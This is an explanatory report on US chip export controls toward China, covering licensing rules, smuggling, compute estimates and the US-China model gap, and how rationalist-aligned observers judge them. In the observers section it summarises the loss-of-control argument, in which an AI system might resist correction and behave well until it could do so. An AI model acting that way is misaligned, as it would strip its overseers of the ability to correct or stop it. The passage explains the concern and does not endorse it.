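# US Policy Toward China on AI Safety: How It Compares With the Alternatives, and How Rationalist-Aligned Observers Judge It

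## What is US policy toward China on AI, and who is judging it?

US policy toward China on artificial intelligence consists mainly of limits on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or the machines for making them, to China, and it has denied licences for the best chips by default. The Biden administration widened these limits year by year. The second Trump administration dropped the last and broadest of the Biden rules, blocked a weaker chip and then allowed it, and approved the sale of a stronger one in exchange for a 25% share of the proceeds. In November 2026 it moved against Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. The United States also opened talks with China that year on the dangers of AI.

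Some of the most careful debate about this mixture comes from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Most of their writers and researchers think that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they disagree about what that means for policy toward China. Some want tighter chip controls, while others think the danger is the very race that the controls are meant to help the US win.

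### Chips, licences and a unit of chip power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it depends mostly on the number and quality of their chips. Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, through repeated arithmetic on a large body of data. A developer with more compute can train a bigger model, try more experiments and run more copies of the result. Data and algorithms matter too, but no country keeps them to itself for long, because methods spread through papers, open releases and people who change jobs. Chips are easier to hold on to. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and plants in Taiwan make them with tools from a handful of firms such as ASML of the Netherlands. For a government that wants to slow a rival's AI, chips are the easiest ingredient to count and to stop at a border.

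The legal instrument is the export control, a rule that requires a licence before a company may send a listed item to a listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. It may decide case by case, or start from a presumption of approval or of denial. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The rules can also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US control because the plant used American technology, software or equipment.

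To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the official text of the October 2023 rule:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation is the step D = A × B + C, which a chip repeats many times when it trains or runs a model. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts that step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. In the example given in the notes, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a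 TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, or 3.3 times the threshold.

BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer's figures allow, at whichever bit length gives the largest product. It ignores the extra speed chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers like to advertise. It also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. Without a test like this, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sell more of them.

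TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch the numbers it has to multiply. Arithmetic speed is usually the main constraint on training, but memory bandwidth often matters more for inference, which means running a finished model. Nvidia took advantage of TPP leaving it out.

### From the first controls to the H200

The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. It put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, a register of organisations that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign plants made for Huawei. A listed company can get around such controls by moving business to a firm with a different name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese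 government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some of its research teams and technology to Honor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted from restricting sales to named buyers to restricting products by their performance. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to any buyer in China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain equipment for making them. Nvidia now needed a licence to sell China its A100 and H100 chips, and it had a response ready within weeks. It sold China the A800 and H800 instead, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

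BIS wrote the October 2023 rule in response to the A800 and H800. It simplified its test to rely on TPP and performance density, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries from which chips might be re-exported to China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with fast memory but fewer processing cores. The H20's TPP was low enough for Nvidia to sell it in China, but the chip was still rather good for inference.

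In 2024, BIS focused on the supply chain behind the chips. It imposed country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, widened the rules on chipmaking tools and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. On 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners needed no licence. Most other countries could buy chips for approved data centres, each up to a cumulative cap on computing power. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted Chinese use of cloud services in third countries and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed American models, those whose developers do not publish the weights.

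The rule lasted four months. Industry and allied governments objected to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took a year and a half.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In August it approved sales of the H20 and the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20 and, in the Congressional Research Service's account, effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. BIS had similarly lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth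 magnets, which American manufacturers need. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier administrations had used them chiefly for national security. Former officials objected that Washington had always refused to bargain over such controls when Beijing asked.

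On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much larger step than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 is the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, surpassed only by Blackwell and its successors. It has the same TPP as the H100 and better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasoning in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), where Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

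The legal text followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement and changed the default answer. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. (The bandwidth limit repairs, for these chips, the gap that the H20 had exploited.) AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, slips in just under the ceiling. The conditions are long:

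- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale delays no American order and takes no foundry capacity away from American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, inside the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

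The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would ordinarily have no reason to pass through the United States on their way to China, but they must now enter the country for testing. The Congressional Research Service's legal analysts found three reasons to doubt that this is legal. The tariff law lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, and this scheme looks more like "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The analysts did not predict how a court would rule, but they noted that few parties could sue and that chip companies have little wish to, since they might lose their licences if they won.

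The policy had produced no sales of Nvidia's H200 to China by 24 February 2026, an export enforcement official told a House committee (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Some sales evidently followed, because Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The company still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region during the three months to October. So far, the H200 decision matters more as a precedent than for the compute it has delivered.

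### Renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that cannot buy American AI chips may still be able to use them through remote access, which means paying to use chips that stay in a data centre in another country. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, buying far more than their own economies would suggest. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some to diversion of the chips themselves. The 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover rental. After the AI Diffusion Rule lapsed, many companies assumed that rental was legal.

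BIS began to correct that impression on 31 May 2026. It issued guidance, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises, reminding exporters that a sale to a Chinese-owned company needs a licence even if the company is located in, say, Singapore. BIS made a larger change on 16 November, when it released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. The rule's central provision requires a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The same applies to access by companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

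Each H100 counts for 15,832 toward the threshold of 12,000,000, so a data centre can rent up to 757 of them to Chinese customers without crossing it. Newer chips use up the allowance faster, as the National Law Review's figures show. The last column adds whether each chip is weak enough for an outright sale to China to get case-by-case review under the January rule.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Below the January ceiling of 21,000? |
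|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 | No |

An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a developer running 757 of them at 40% of that rate for ninety days would get about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A competent laboratory could train a useful model with that much computation, though nothing near the largest. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed more by this one measure, since a customer could buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

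The rule puts the burden of enforcement on sellers, who must find out who their customers' customers are. A chip supplier has to obtain the data centre's screening records, including who owns each client. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule still applies after the sale, so an operator who later begins serving Chinese clients above the threshold needs a licence. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

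At the same time, BIS restricted two other ways for China to get compute. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia much as before. The rule also gives foreign chip plants fewer ways to treat a chip from a Chinese designer as harmless.

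The text leaves some gaps. It covers foreign data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States falls outside it. It also excludes computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or product. The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share work over a network, so a company could presumably rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because linking the sites would make them count together, but it could serve many users. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the counting method as points on which companies should send comments to BIS.

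BIS also maintains that large-scale chip rental to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because it considers a chip exported to serve a Chinese client to be exported "for" that client. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. The dispute is over whether data centres across South-East Asia spent three years breaking a rule that was hardly enforced, or were lawfully using the largest gap in the controls, which stayed open until last month.

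### Models, China's own list, and the bills in Congress

The November rule tightened access to chips but formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on the weights of advanced closed models. The repeal changed little in practice because BIS had not enforced that control since May 2025 and American companies have commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret.

China moved the other way on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through open releases or papers, and promises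 simpler licensing for future open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing already restricts exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, partly in retaliation for the chip rules. The new list would give it similar control over Chinese AI, whose downloadable models many foreign companies now use.

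The US measures described so far are all executive actions, which the next official can reverse with a notice in the Federal Register. Congress is trying to write some of them into law. It has considered three bills together, and a fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House and would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself.

The original version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip sales to China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The current version would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking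 or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, but in the week of 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some of its foreign cloud customers to run tracking software. The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose US controls on those countries' companies.

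The bills had been in progress for months before two events in November improved their chances. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the anger in both parties that followed. All three bills were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by 11 November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the administration had offered technical comments but had not endorsed them. On 3 December the sponsors won the consent of the last committee chairman they needed. Eastland reported the next day that the final text was due within days. The measures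 are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The observers

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, especially about probabilities and their own biases. The best-known related site is Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Effective altruism began at about the same time, largely in Oxford, and tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its adherents fund malaria nets, campaigns for farm animals and research on AI, and they debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two groups share many members, and people from both now work in AI companies, research institutes and Washington. "Rationalist-aligned observers" is a loose name for all of these people,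 including some who would reject both labels.

Most of them consider loss of control the greatest danger. It means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. They argue that alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, is hard because developers reward good behaviour in training instead of writing a system's aims into it directly, and several different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Whatever a system is trying to achieve over the long run, they add, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. A superintelligence in the first sense might resist correction successfully,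 and might behave well until it could, in which case people would get no second attempt.

Critics dispute each step of the argument. Some doubt that trained systems have stable long-term aims, while others expect failures to appear early and be small enough to fix. The observers also put very different probabilities on the outcome. Still, the argument explains their unusual view of China policy. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it matters less whether an American or a Chinese company builds the first one. But it may matter a good deal how far ahead the leading company is when it gets close, because a developer with a lead, in months or compute, can use some of it to work on safety. The same fear can therefore lead people to want either to stop the race or to have America win it by a wide margin.

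The introduction to the October 2023 rule justifies the chip controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, high-tech surveillance and China's aim of surpassing the United States militarily. It does not mention loss of control of AI. Observers who ask whether the controls make AI safer are therefore judging the policy by a purpose that officials did not give it. That is fair, since a policy can serve ends that officials never considered, but controls that work against the Chinese army do not necessarily reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system.

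### Six strategies and five tests

Six basic options are under discussion. Governments can combine some of them, and current US policy mixes denial and sale with a little dialogue.

- Deny chips and race. The United States keeps China short of compute, develops AI as fast as it can and relies on its lead. The Biden rules fit this description, and the three bills in Congress would restore much of it.
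- Deny chips and negotiate. The controls stay, but mainly as something to give up in return for Chinese commitments on AI risk. Washington has already traded controls in this way, though for magnets.
- Sell chips. American companies supply the Chinese market, take the revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The H200 decision was a partial move in this direction.
- Regulate at home. The United States binds its own developers to safety rules whatever China does.
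- Agree a joint limit. Both countries undertake not to build AI beyond some level, and each checks by technical and legal means that the other complies. Specialists call the checking verification.
- Deter by threat. Each government lets the other know that it would sabotage or attack a project that seemed about to yield decisive superiority.

Five tests apply to each strategy. Loss of control comes first because the observers put it first and say it could be irreversible. Misuse is the danger that a person, a group or a state deliberately uses AI to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Chips and models affect misuse differently, since anyone with a copy of a downloadable model can keep using it long after the export rules change. War covers both a conflict that AI provokes, such as a strike on a data centre, and one that the chip controls make more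 likely by raising the stakes over Taiwan. Concentration of power is the possibility that a company, a government or a few people inside one gain control over AI that nobody else can check. This test can conflict with the first, because a commanding American lead might leave more time for safety work but also leave whoever holds it with no rival.

The record since 2022 bears most directly on the test of feasibility. To be feasible, a strategy has to get through Congress or survive without it, withstand lobbying by the companies it hurts, keep allies on board, and last longer than China needs to adapt. Nvidia redesigned its chips within weeks of the first rule, and BIS took a year to respond. The AI Diffusion Rule, the most complete attempt so far to govern where AI chips go, did not survive the first change of president.

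## How much have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, in large part because of the chip controls, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Supporters of the controls tend to cite the compute figures and opponents the model rankings, though these measure different things. Neither shows how long the American advantage will last, which depends mostly on how many good chips China can make.

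### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. For example, two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on the AI industry, concluded in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is the latest worldwide count, published in *Geopolitics of AI* and based on customs records and domestic production figures. Epoch AI's earlier count of who owns the chips, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Google's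 holding. It left out smuggled chips, which would add roughly three percentage points and bring it closer to the later count.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and put the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen that number, estimated the compute Chinese companies would need to run their services and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second analyst says the estimate involved a lot of guesswork and warns that both totals could be wrong by the same amount.

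Counting chips without regard to their speed gives a much lower ratio. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about three to one. American chips are faster on average, so the gap in computing power is wider. China may also have more computing power than public data show. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems, and China discloses little about its clusters.

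China's total compute is an imperfect guide to what one company can train. CSIS argues that the main question is whether China can gather enough of its compute in one place to support at least one leading developer. Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests that this is hard to do with Chinese chips. The data centre has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

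The ratio is more lopsided for new chips, which soon matter more than old stock because each generation is much faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has warned against selling China better chips, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. In the most extreme case, with every American chip company selling China comparable products, China would gain 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

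These ratios are less certain than they look. In a related analysis, IFP put the no-export figure between 21 and 49, depending on whether Blackwell chips are rated on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips run much faster on 4-bit numbers and the H100 does not, so the fairer rating depends on how much of a developer's work can tolerate the lower precision. Few H200s reached China legally, which puts 2026 much closer to the no-export case than to the others, although smuggling continued.

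### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have obtained most of its compute illegally.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second starts inside China, where reselling the banned chips is legal and reporters have found dozens of dealers, and multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but each calculation relies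 on a very uncertain guess. The first assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diversion, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second allows for a dealer selling anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

Two cases account for most of the alleged total. US prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China, but the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly Blackwell chips, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown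 where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Trade statistics, like the criminal cases, suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices do misclassify goods, but one would expect a gap this large if smugglers had declared the servers as something else when they left Malaysia.

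Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz noted that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had contradicted this. Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026 at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, where the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The scale of the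 smuggling remains uncertain.

The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure and, as far as the author knows, do not give it to the US government either. The top of the range is hard to believe, since Chinese companies would then be using several times as much compute abroad as exists in China. If ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million is about right, and a little under 2 million of that is inside China, including smuggled chips, then subtraction gives a crude but better estimate of about 800,000 rented. Renting would then be a larger leak than smuggling, and most of it was open and arguably legal until BIS issued its rule in November 2026.

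### How many months behind?

Researchers measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did it for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own set of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has looked only at hacking, and Clark (2026) reports its results in *Import AI 465*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, also looks only at hacking. *China is having another AI moment*, in the Hindustan Times, describes the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle's comparison of public and private tests.

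Other estimates of the gap come with less explanation. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that it has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could be as long as nine months.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
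|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 |
| British institute, in Clark | Open and closed models on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 |
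| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models on public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Graylin | No stated method | 2 to 3 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Up to 9 |

Three of the rows compare open, downloadable models with closed ones. The leading open models are now mostly Chinese, so these rows come close to comparing the two countries.

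Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and may train toward them, even unintentionally. The gap Tveit Ihle measured nearly doubles when the questions are secret. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with the American models of early 2026, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has political motives, but Tveit Ihle has no stake in American policy and got a similar result.

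The measured gap also depends on the type of task. On a test of working at a computer's command line, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85. On long programming projects, the same two models scored 13 and 26, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by about 5% on the first test and 50% on the second. A single figure, such as the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity, is thus not very informative. When two models both score close to full marks, a small difference can represent many months of work. For a related reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring several years of progress with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own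 period.

Timing also distorts the measured gap, which is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best American models in one ranking of web-design code, and the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

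The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

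All these comparisons use publicly available models, which favours China. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. The best unreleased American models are therefore probably further ahead than any public ranking shows.

Graylin's estimate of two to three months looks too low. The essay's evidence is mostly about popularity, such as four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 being Chinese. Those models cost around a tenth as much as American ones, so people have good reason to use them even if they are worse. Six to nine months fits the evidence best for released models in late 2026, and UDN's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷* quotes a former White House AI chief who gave the same range in June.

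The trend is less clear. CAISI saw the gap widening in the spring, while the research firm Artificial Analysis found it steady and the British institute found it narrowing on hacking tasks. If the controls are steadily making Chinese models fall further behind, the effect is too small to show up consistently in these measurements.

### Why the shortage costs only months

Chinese laboratories can trail by only about half a year despite a sevenfold shortage of compute because a follower can skip most of the leader's failed experiments, and because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet Kimi K2 Thinking is far better, scoring 145 on an index that puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5, which came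 out three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 150, and Epoch AI's rather speculative estimate of its training compute is 16 times as high as the figure for Moonshot's model.

Chinese laboratories can also learn from American models by distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This transfers skills that the American company spent heavily to develop, without any chips crossing a border. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, The Korea Times reported. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of running a coordinated operation against its models. As of July, Moonshot had not responded publicly.

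Evidence that Chinese companies distil American models does not show how much they gain from it. Graylin replies that nearly all laboratories, including American ones, distil one another's models, and that about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China. Interconnects also looks beyond distillation and attributes much of Zhipu's ability to keep up to fast releases. Kimi K3's poor hacking results are slight evidence that distillation does matter, and The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for them. American companies block most requests for working attack code, so a model that learned from their models' answers would have seen little of it.

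Distillation still takes chips, both to train the new model and to serve its users. Because the imitator learns from models the leader has already released, distillation is more useful for staying six months behind than for getting ahead.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training computation. At the start of 2026, Chinese developers were pessimistic about overtaking American models before 2030, according to Hindustan Times, though by June one of Zhipu's founders was predicting that China would match then-current American models within months. Ahmed, citing Reuters, reported in November that Zhipu had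 delayed releases after losing access to chips. A company short of chips has a motive to blame the ban for its disappointments, but few companies would make a costly product delay just to support that claim.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia's figure is 5.9 million, and its chips are much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Even with the estimates most favorable to Huawei within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6%.

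High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI reached its total by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory of a kind that Chinese plants already make in quantity. It is good enough for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request.
- 430,000 are an older model, the 910C, which uses up stockpiled Samsung memory and memory that Huawei smuggled in 2025.
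- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

A third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory that the controls were meant to keep out, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as the whole Chinese supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

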